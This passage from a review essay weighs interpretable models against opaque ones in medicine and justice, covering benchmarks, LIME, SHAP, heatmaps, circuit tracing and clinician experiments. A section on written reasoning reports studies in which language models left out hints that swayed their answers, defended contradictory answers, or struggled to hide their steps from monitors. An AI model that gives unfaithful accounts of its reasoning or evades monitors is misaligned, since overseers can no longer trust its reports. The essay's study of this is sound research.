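Adding terms for pairs of facts can recover much of this loss. In Koike's tests in *BAM* (2026), adding pairs cut the typical error of an additive model that predicted bicycle hire from about 100 to 49. One likely reason is that the hour of the day matters differently on working days and at weekends, which separate curves for hour and day cannot show. However, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models compete well with neural networks on data in tables, particularly small ones, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on many facts acting together.

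Even so, interpretable models often match opaque ones. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces test results for the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that includes pairwise interactions. Its AUC was 0.928 for predicting income, against 0.927 for XGBoost. For heart disease it was 0.898 against 0.851, and for card fraud both reached 0.981. These figures come from the documentation of the software that implements the model, so its developers may have chosen tasks that suit it. In the business school magazine *INSEAD Knowledge*, researchers describe their wider study of nearly 100 datasets. On almost 70% of them, a more explainable model was no less accurate.

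Larger rankings are less favourable to interpretable models. *TabArena* (2025) rates models across 51 datasets with Elo scores, as in chess. The explainable boosting machine reached 1292 at its best, against 1569 for a neural network called RealMLP. That 277-point gap means the network should win about 83% of direct comparisons, though the wins may be small. On an average dataset, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than the explainable boosting machine's. If error means the distance from a perfect AUC, a reduction of that size would raise an AUC of 0.900 to about 0.914.

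Networks have since moved further ahead. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a November report from Neuralk-AI, pretrained networks now lead the TabArena ranking, above carefully tuned collections of decision trees. Developers train such a network once, usually on artificial tables. For a new table, it takes the rows with known answers and predicts the rest without further training. A hospital using one would therefore have no weights specific to its task to inspect.

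These rankings weaken Rudin's claim that no algorithm clearly dominated on structured data. Her narrower claim, that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable, still holds, because a model that ranks highest on average can tie with an interpretable one on the specific task a hospital or court needs it for.

Models described as interpretable can also be hard to interpret. Koike argues that the curves and grids in standard additive models are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against domain knowledge. Koike's alternative adds up 15 simple functions shaped like hills or valleys, each depending on at most two input variables. For predicting income, it reached an AUC of 0.912, against 0.929 for the explainable boosting machine with pairwise interactions. Some of the accuracy of models considered interpretable may therefore depend on detail that people cannot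 interpret.

### Images and text

A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks bring major gains for images, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into them. She and her colleagues designed networks that recognise a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might add up how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of a clay-colored sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. People can see which parts were compared, but the networks still measure resemblance through layers that nobody can interpret.

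One of the strongest recent results for this approach comes from chest X-rays. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, cut each image into 64 squares. One network scores every square separately, and the model averages the scores:

risk = sigmoid((z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄) / 64)

Here each z is the score of one square. The model reached an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same type of network applied to the whole image. A doctor can see exactly how much each square contributed. If the model relied on the word "portable", as the network Rudin describes did, the doctor would see a large contribution from the square containing that word. But the doctor cannot see why a square of lung received a high score, because a neural network produced the score.

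Wienholt and colleagues also checked whether the model's strongest evidence lay inside the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal. It did in only 48.5% of cases, though a common post-hoc method did worse, at 37.6%.

Models that use medical concepts give fuller reasons, but can lose more accuracy. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) compares an interpretable model with opaque ones on microscope slides of tissue. The interpretable model described each small piece of a slide using about 25 concepts from a bank of 989 that pathologists would recognise. Its AUC averaged 0.90 over seven tasks, against 0.96 for the best opaque model. The researchers consider this difference small, but in 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative slide, the interpretable model would put about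 100 in the wrong order and the opaque one about 40.

Developers can narrow such accuracy gaps in ways that make a model less interpretable. A concept bottleneck model first identifies concepts in an image and then predicts only from those concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this restriction often lowers accuracy, and that some developers respond by adding units that bypass the concepts. The paper's method instead trains the interpretable part to imitate an opaque model.

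A bypass can also arise by accident. If a model gives a mole a score of 0.73 for "irregular border", the exact number may carry information unrelated to borders that the later part of the model uses. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how this leakage can produce high accuracy with unfaithful explanations. High accuracy in an interpretable image model is therefore weak evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability unless its developers have tested for leakage.

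Neural networks have a larger lead in accuracy on free text. A model that counts chosen words in a doctor's notes may be enough for a simple sorting task, but no interpretable model comes close to the accuracy of large language models on long and varied medical histories. For such histories, an institution that insists on an interpretable model has to accept much lower accuracy or turn the text into a table first. To make the table, people have to decide which facts to record, and the model can't use anything they leave out.

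### What a small gap means for patients

Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people, of whom 600 have a disease. A neural network with a sensitivity of 90% finds 540 of them, and an interpretable model with a sensitivity of 87% finds 522. The network finds 18 more people, who might otherwise be treated too late.

This comparison assumes that both models raise the same number of false alarms. If the network's specificity is only half a percentage point lower, it will wrongly flag about 497 more of the 99,400 healthy people. Whether finding 18 more patients justifies those false alarms depends on the disease and on what happens after a warning. The false alarms would be easier to justify if they led to a harmless second blood test than if they led to surgery. The AUC alone cannot settle this, because it does not show how many people a model will flag at the threshold the hospital chooses.

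The network's advantage must also hold outside the test. If the network relies on a shortcut and its sensitivity falls to 85% on new equipment, it will find 510 patients, 12 fewer than the interpretable model if that model's sensitivity stays at 87%.

### Rudin's two proposed mandates

The stronger of Rudin's two proposals for making developers look for readable models is the ban already described, on black boxes that an interpretable model can match. The burden would fall on the seller, and Rudin compares selling an unnecessary black box to false advertising. Because companies could no longer earn licence fees by keeping their models secret, she suggests paying the creators of readable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. She accepts that a ban that is too broad could discourage companies from developing useful products.

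The ban would need a definition of equal performance. In Bell and colleagues' housing task, the models had nearly equal overall accuracy but differed by seven percentage points on the houses that assessors would inspect. Regulators would have to choose a measure for each use and decide how small a difference to ignore. They would also have to decide whether a model with thousands of curves, or an X-ray model that adds up unexplained scores, counts as interpretable.

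Rudin's weaker proposal avoids some of these problems. It would require anyone who introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A hospital could then decide whether finding 18 more patients with a network was worth losing a readable model, and a court could see that a black box would be no more accurate.

A company could still build a weak interpretable model to make its own product look better. Rudin says researchers already have an incentive to put less effort into the methods they compare with their own, but she expects fear of criticism to limit this. Good interpretable models also take work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train.

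Regulators could give outsiders the data and ask them to build the competing model. The outsiders might find an interpretable model that performs as well as a black box, as Rudin's team did in a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would fail to repay credit, and then to explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won the FICO Recognition Prize.

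## Proofs and tests of explanations produced for opaque models

If an institution finds no interpretable model as accurate as its neural network, it could keep the network and use a separate program to explain its outputs, as the organisers of the FICO contest expected entrants to do. These post-hoc explanations leave the network's accuracy unchanged, so if they were faithful, nobody would have to choose between accuracy and explanation. Researchers have proved limits on what people can learn from such explanations and tested whether they match what networks compute.

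### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction with a simple model that imitates the opaque one on similar cases. It has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a doctor's note or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with some parts removed at random.
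3. Run the opaque model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, usually a sum over a few parts.

In mathematical terms, the program looks for the simple model g with the lowest value of

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, L measures how far g's outputs are from f's, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω penalizes complexity. The formula's weights are the explanation. In an example where a model predicts flu, sneezing and a headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

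SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. It starts from the model's average prediction, adds the patient's facts one at a time and records how much each fact changes the prediction. The changes depend on the order, so it averages them over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

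M is the number of inputs, S is a set of facts already added, and v(S) is the average prediction with those facts fixed. The sum covers every set S that does not include fact i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

The toy network from the start gives a patient with both A and B a risk of 0.57. If its four kinds of patient are equally common, the average risk is 0.53 overall, 0.76 among patients with A, and 0.36 among patients with B.

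| Order | Average risk | Change from A | Change from B | Patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.53 | +0.23 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| B, then A | 0.53 | +0.21 | −0.17 | 0.57 |
| SHAP value (mean) | 0.53 | +0.22 | −0.18 | 0.57 |

SHAP assigns each input a contribution to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up such contributions, only SHAP always matches the model's output, gives no credit to missing inputs, and never lowers an input's credit when the model changes to depend on it more.

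But a doctor could easily misread the −0.18. Without B, the same patient would have a risk of 0.94, so B lowers this patient's risk by 0.37, about twice its SHAP value. The two numbers differ because SHAP compares the patient with the average of a group in which half the patients have B. If everyone in that group had B, B's SHAP value would be zero, even though the network was the same.

With more inputs, there are soon too many sets of facts to check, so programs usually estimate SHAP values from a sample. Many also assume that the inputs are independent, so they may run the model on impossible patients, such as a newborn with a history of smoking.

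A saliency map, or heatmap, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In the version by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, a program calculates how fast the score for a label changes as each pixel changes:

saliency of a pixel = |∂ score / ∂ pixel|

For the toy patient with A and B, the sum before the sigmoid rises by 3.5 per unit of A and falls by 3 per unit of B. A saliency map would show 3.5 and 3, but not that A raises the risk and B lowers it. These rates hold only for small changes. Removing B raises the sum by 2.5, not 3, because hidden unit h2 cannot fall below zero. Grad-CAM, a later method, uses one of the network's last layers and highlights regions instead of single pixels.

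### Whether an approximation is good enough

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, because if it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and readers can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while using different information from the model. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these records, so a formula that includes race can imitate a score that doesn't use it. She also criticises saliency maps for showing where the important pixels are but not how the network uses them. In one example, the maps for "Siberian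 husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog were almost identical.

Her argument against perfect faithfulness applies to explanations meant to replace the whole model. A narrower statement can be completely true. "Without B, this patient's risk would have been 0.94" is true of the toy network, though it leaves out most of what the network does.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that regulators should not require post-hoc explanations of medical AI. They think these explanations produce "ersatz understanding", in which doctors wrongly believe they understand the model. Changing a few pixels may also produce a very different explanation, and an approximate explanation can make it harder to find the cause of a mistake. Requiring explanations could also push developers towards models that are easy to approximate, which may be less accurate on images or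 genetic data. Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask for clinical trials of higher-risk devices, and let users see how the output changes when they change the inputs. They make an exception for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where they recommend an interpretable model from the outset, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations can be useful even if they only approximate how a model works. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose explanations may not match how they reached their judgments. If an explanation helps a doctor predict how a model would respond to different inputs, the doctor understands something about the model. Doctors can also combine the explanation with information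 about the model's training data, reliability and known weaknesses to justify their decisions.

These two positions are compatible, because an explanation can be useful without being a sensible legal requirement. But Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with insincere reasons. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal because it threatens the manager's own role, but blames the budget. The budget may be a good reason, but finding more money would not change the decision. Similarly, an unfaithful explanation of a model can mislead people about what would change the model's output.

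### How hard it is to answer exact questions

A program could answer precise questions about a model instead of relying on approximation. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how much computation this takes for decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks with yes/no inputs and outputs. A decision diagram is a flowchart that never tests the same input twice on one path, and decision trees are a simple type. A linear model compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.

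The toy network can illustrate their questions if any risk of 0.5 or more counts as "high". For the patient with both A and B:

- Can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? Yes, with one change, because removing A lowers the risk to 0.15.
- Is there a set of at most k inputs that settles the decision, whatever the others are? Yes, A alone settles it, because the risk with A is either 0.94 or 0.57.
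- Does a particular set of inputs settle the decision? B does not, because the risk with B is either 0.57 or 0.15.
- If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to "high"? With B fixed, one of the two ways does.

B has a SHAP value of −0.18 for this patient but does not affect the decision at this threshold. An explanation of a score can therefore be a poor explanation of the decision based on it.

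Barceló and colleagues proved these results:

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest set that settles the decision | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Whether a given set settles the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Number of ways that lead to "yes" | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

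"Easy" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that no method can achieve this in every case, if standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP are true. The names in brackets are standard classes of difficult problems.

In a linear model, the effect of each input on the decision doesn't depend on the other inputs. To find the smallest change that would alter the decision, a program can rank the inputs by how strongly they support it and change the strongest first. This doesn't work for a neural network, where the effect of one input can depend on many others.

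Every question was at least as hard to answer for networks as for the simpler models, but neither of the simpler models was always easier than the other. Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard for a decision tree but easy for a linear model. Counting is easy for a decision tree, but for linear models it is in the same complexity class as for networks. A program can still efficiently approximate the count for linear models, which is impossible for networks under standard assumptions. If the size of the weights is limited and a further unproved assumption holds, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

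These results describe the worst case, so a program may still answer many real questions quickly. They also do not measure human understanding, since a linear model with 10,000 weights would count as easy to explain. But they matter to a bank that wants to tell an applicant, "Your income and debt were enough to refuse you, whatever else was in your file." The bank could check that claim quickly for a linear model, but might be unable to check it for a large network.

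### When an explanation adds information

An explanation can be correct and still tell people almost nothing about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues examined this problem in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). They start with someone who knows what family of models the opaque model belongs to and has seen one prediction. Many models in the family could have made that prediction, and the explanation rules some of them out. It is informative if

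R(models that fit the prediction and the explanation) < R(models that fit the prediction)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a group of models can fit random labels. If the remaining models can fit random labels just as well as before, the explanation reveals little about how the model behaves in other cases.

If the model is known to be linear, one prediction and its gradient (the rate of change for each input) determine the whole formula. But if the formula may also contain tiny, steep ripples, the gradient at one point may reflect only a ripple, so it is no longer informative.

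Günther and colleagues proved that gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function (roughly, any function with a smooth graph). SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even though SHAP values depend on much more than the model's behaviour near one patient. SHAP remains uninformative even for additive models if each curve can be a tree of any depth.

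The explanations become informative when the models are simpler. Gradients are informative if their size and rate of change are limited, and SHAP is informative for shallow trees if R is measured on enough cases. Developers can also add information to an explanation, for example by guaranteeing that it varies only slightly for patients within a certain distance of this one.

A hospital that receives only a list of SHAP values therefore cannot conclude much about how a complex model will treat the next patient. But this definition does not cover every use of an explanation. A counterfactual can help the person it concerns even if it reveals little about the model in general.

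### Tests of whether explanations match the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a heatmap of what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in these tests, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps with random weights. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

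*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used a version of the test in which each image contained more than one object, but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, so its earlier failure depended partly on the task.

Passing the random-weights test does not make a heatmap useful to a doctor. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on 25,554 images from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Both networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps passed the random-weights test. But depending on the network and site, 47% to 66% of positive findings were false alarms, and the heatmaps were little help in identifying them.

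Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector that already used the network's confidence. This raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by heatmap slightly increased the share of false findings. The researchers explain that a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence in the chest, so its heatmap looks as plausible as a correct one. LIME and SHAP gave no better warning of errors. The study tested only one property of the heatmaps and did not include radiologists using them.

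Ordinary validation found a more serious problem. At Stanford, the same network's sensitivity to edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although the network still ranked patients reasonably well. A hospital could find and correct this drop by testing the network on local patients and resetting the threshold.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps from newer models that answer written questions about medical images. It checked whether the highlighted areas overlapped with marked abnormalities more than with randomly placed boxes, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering them changed the output. Every one of these models failed at least one check, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

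Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model might give a risk of 0.9 to patients with one or both of two findings and 0.1 to those with neither. A patient has both findings, and the explanation names only the first. If a tester keeps only that finding, the risk stays at 0.9, so the explanation gets a perfect score for sufficiency. If the tester removes only that finding, the second one keeps the risk at 0.9, so the explanation gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, which measures how much the named findings were needed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure must depend partly on what the explanation is for.

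Removing part of an input can also create a case unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, notes that results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changing the input and training has prepared the model for those kinds of change. Most existing networks were not trained this way. People can also manipulate explanations to make a model look more acceptable than it is.

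### Tracing circuits inside language models

Some researchers look inside the network instead of fitting a simpler model to its outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced circuits in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made of units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable idea. For a given prompt, they calculated how the active features affected each other and the answer. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the original network to see whether its answer changed as expected.

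In one experiment, researchers described to a model a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Its answer was disturbed vision. The researchers found active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. When they suppressed these features, the answer changed to a symptom of a different condition. This experiment provides stronger evidence than a heatmap because it identifies an intermediate step and tests that step's effect on the answer.

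The method is far from ready for routine use. The researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute left out part of the computation. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse, and a patient's record may contain many thousands of words.

Applying the older methods to internal features does not solve the problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features with the effects of changing those features directly. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.28 for the size of the effects and near zero for their direction. SHAP could therefore weakly indicate which features mattered, but not whether they made an output more or less likely.

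### Reasoning that models write out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike MYCIN's trace, this text may not match the steps that produced the answer. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had found the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

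Another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

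Rates from other tests are much lower. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also from 2025, tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is north of another and whether it is south of it. GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory answers and defended both with plausible arguments in 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This test detects only contradictions, so a model can pass it and still omit an important influence from its explanation. Developers have since released newer models, and a hospital would have to measure the rate for its own model and task.

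Written reasoning may be more revealing when a model needs it to solve the problem. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing in tasks they could not complete without written steps. A simple influence, such as a patient's race or a professor's opinion, may affect the answer without a written step.

### Uses in high-risk decisions

A parole board can check a counterfactual like the one about Ruth's missed sessions by rerunning its model. That makes the counterfactual a safer reason to give her than the largest SHAP values, which compare her with an average prisoner and may not show what would reverse the decision.

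LIME and SHAP are more useful to developers looking for faults before anyone uses a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted messages about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. Developers can test such a suspicion by removing the word and rerunning the model. Finding no suspicious words would not prove that the model had no faults.

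Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not have settled the asthma case, because it would have shown the pattern but not the reason for it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this gap remains however accurate the model and faithful the explanation, because neither accuracy nor faithfulness shows that the model works the same way as the world. Circuits have the same limitation, and are currently more useful for investigating a particular failure than for explaining each patient's result.

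A heatmap can direct a radiologist to an area worth examining, but a plausible map is not a good reason to accept the model's finding. Written reasoning can help more, because a doctor can check each claim against the patient's record and medical knowledge. If the claims pass these checks, the argument may justify a treatment even if the model reached its answer in another way. But the argument cannot show that the patient's race had no influence on the model's recommendation. To investigate that, the hospital would have to change the recorded race and other details that reveal it, then see whether the recommendation changes.

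## Experiments and surveys on how people use and value explanations

An explanation, such as a heatmap or a written argument, improves a decision only if the person reading it acts better as a result. Researchers have tested this by showing people the same predictions with and without explanations, and found small and uneven benefits. Others have asked doctors, patients and the public how much they want explanations, and whether they would accept a less accurate model to get them. Respondents strongly wanted explanations, but their willingness to give up accuracy depended on the decision and on how the question was worded.

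### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

An explanation can make a doctor trust a model more, agree with it more often or decide correctly more often, and one of these effects can occur without the others. Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes/no decisions with advice from a model that is right in 80 of them. The table uses invented figures to compare an explanation that makes all advice more convincing with one that helps the doctor tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

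| | Right advice followed, of 80 | Wrong advice followed, of 20 | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 8 | 72 | 76 |
| Convincing explanation | 72 | 16 | 88 | 76 |
| Informative explanation | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

With the convincing explanation, the doctor agrees with the advice in 88 cases instead of 72, but the decisions are no better, because the doctor accepts eight more pieces of right advice and eight more of wrong advice. An experiment that used only right advice would not distinguish the two explanations, since both would raise the doctor's accuracy from 80% to 90%.

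*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved accuracy, but it included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. Few studies measure enough to separate effects on clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found only five that measured all three. Across the studies it covered, clinicians' existing attitudes to AI and the correctness of the advice had more consistent effects than explanations did.

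### Heatmaps and biased predictions

The largest of these experiments with clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), included deliberately bad advice. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, including three from a biased model. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions.

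Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The predictions changed it by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Sarah Jabbour said that an explanation can help only if the clinician understands it.

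The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful effect is still possible, since 7.2 points would be well over half of the loss. But heatmaps were not an adequate safeguard in this trial, because clinicians who saw them were still much less accurate than they had been unaided.

These clinicians also had an easier task than many would face in practice, because the biased models' heatmaps pointed to the wrong parts of the body. Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps for false alarms often look as plausible as those for correct findings. The survey also used written cases, and with real patients the clinicians might take more care or have less time.

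Heatmaps may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

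### Readable models and unusual apartments

Post-hoc heatmaps may fail because they are poor explanations, so a fairer test would use a model that people can read directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four such experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a model that added up weighted facts. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used either eight facts or just two, floor area and number of bathrooms. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

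In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. On ordinary apartments, people who had a model made better estimates than people without one, though they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

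The researchers then showed them an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weight for bathrooms corrected the prediction less than people who could not. They also estimated the price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms less accurately. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, gave similar results.

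Two further experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out the strange layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. A hospital could use both remedies with an opaque model by asking doctors for their own diagnosis first and flagging unusual patients.

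These results are consistent with the asthma case, because the pneumonia team examined a model before anyone used it and could ask doctors who knew the disease. The participants in the apartment experiments were not housing experts and had to price one apartment after another. Readability may therefore help the people who check a model more than the people who use it every day.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

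More favourable evidence comes from an experiment with language models. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4 in different forms:

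| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Agreement when GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. Radiologists who saw it were also 7.2 points more accurate (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

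Part of that advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better advice from the effect of seeing the reasoning. In one analysis, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning group still did better. In another, they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, and found no significant benefit from the reasoning. This second analysis also left out the cases where the format had most affected the advice.

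Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, which radiologists often followed even when its first choice was wrong. But radiologists agreed with wrong advice about 30% of the time whether they saw a diagnosis with reasoning or a diagnosis alone, so the figures don't show that adding reasoning to a diagnosis helps. The soundness of the reasoning also seemed to matter little. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists agreed with it in 90.8% of cases if its reasoning was correct and 94.0% if its reasoning was wrong. GPT-4 working alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

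Other experiments suggest that explanations can help clinicians catch errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes one in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct AI recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the review warns that clinicians sometimes relied on AI too much, particularly when they found an explanation very reassuring or were short of time.

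Experiments with judges are scarcer. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) relies on an experiment with risk scores in pre-trial decisions, the only one of its kind for which the paper's researchers could find full public results. That experiment measured the effect of giving judges a score, so it cannot show whether an explanation would have helped them notice a wrong score. The medical results may not apply to judges, who cannot check a prediction about a defendant's future the way a radiologist can check a diagnosis against a scan.

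### What doctors and the public say they want

Claims that explanation matters more than accuracy often start from the MYCIN team's survey of doctors. In *An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), 146 doctors rated 15 statements about what an advice program should do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Being able to explain its decisions to doctors ranked first, with an average of 1.42. Never making an error in treatment planning ranked 13th, at −0.25, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked 14th, at −0.45.

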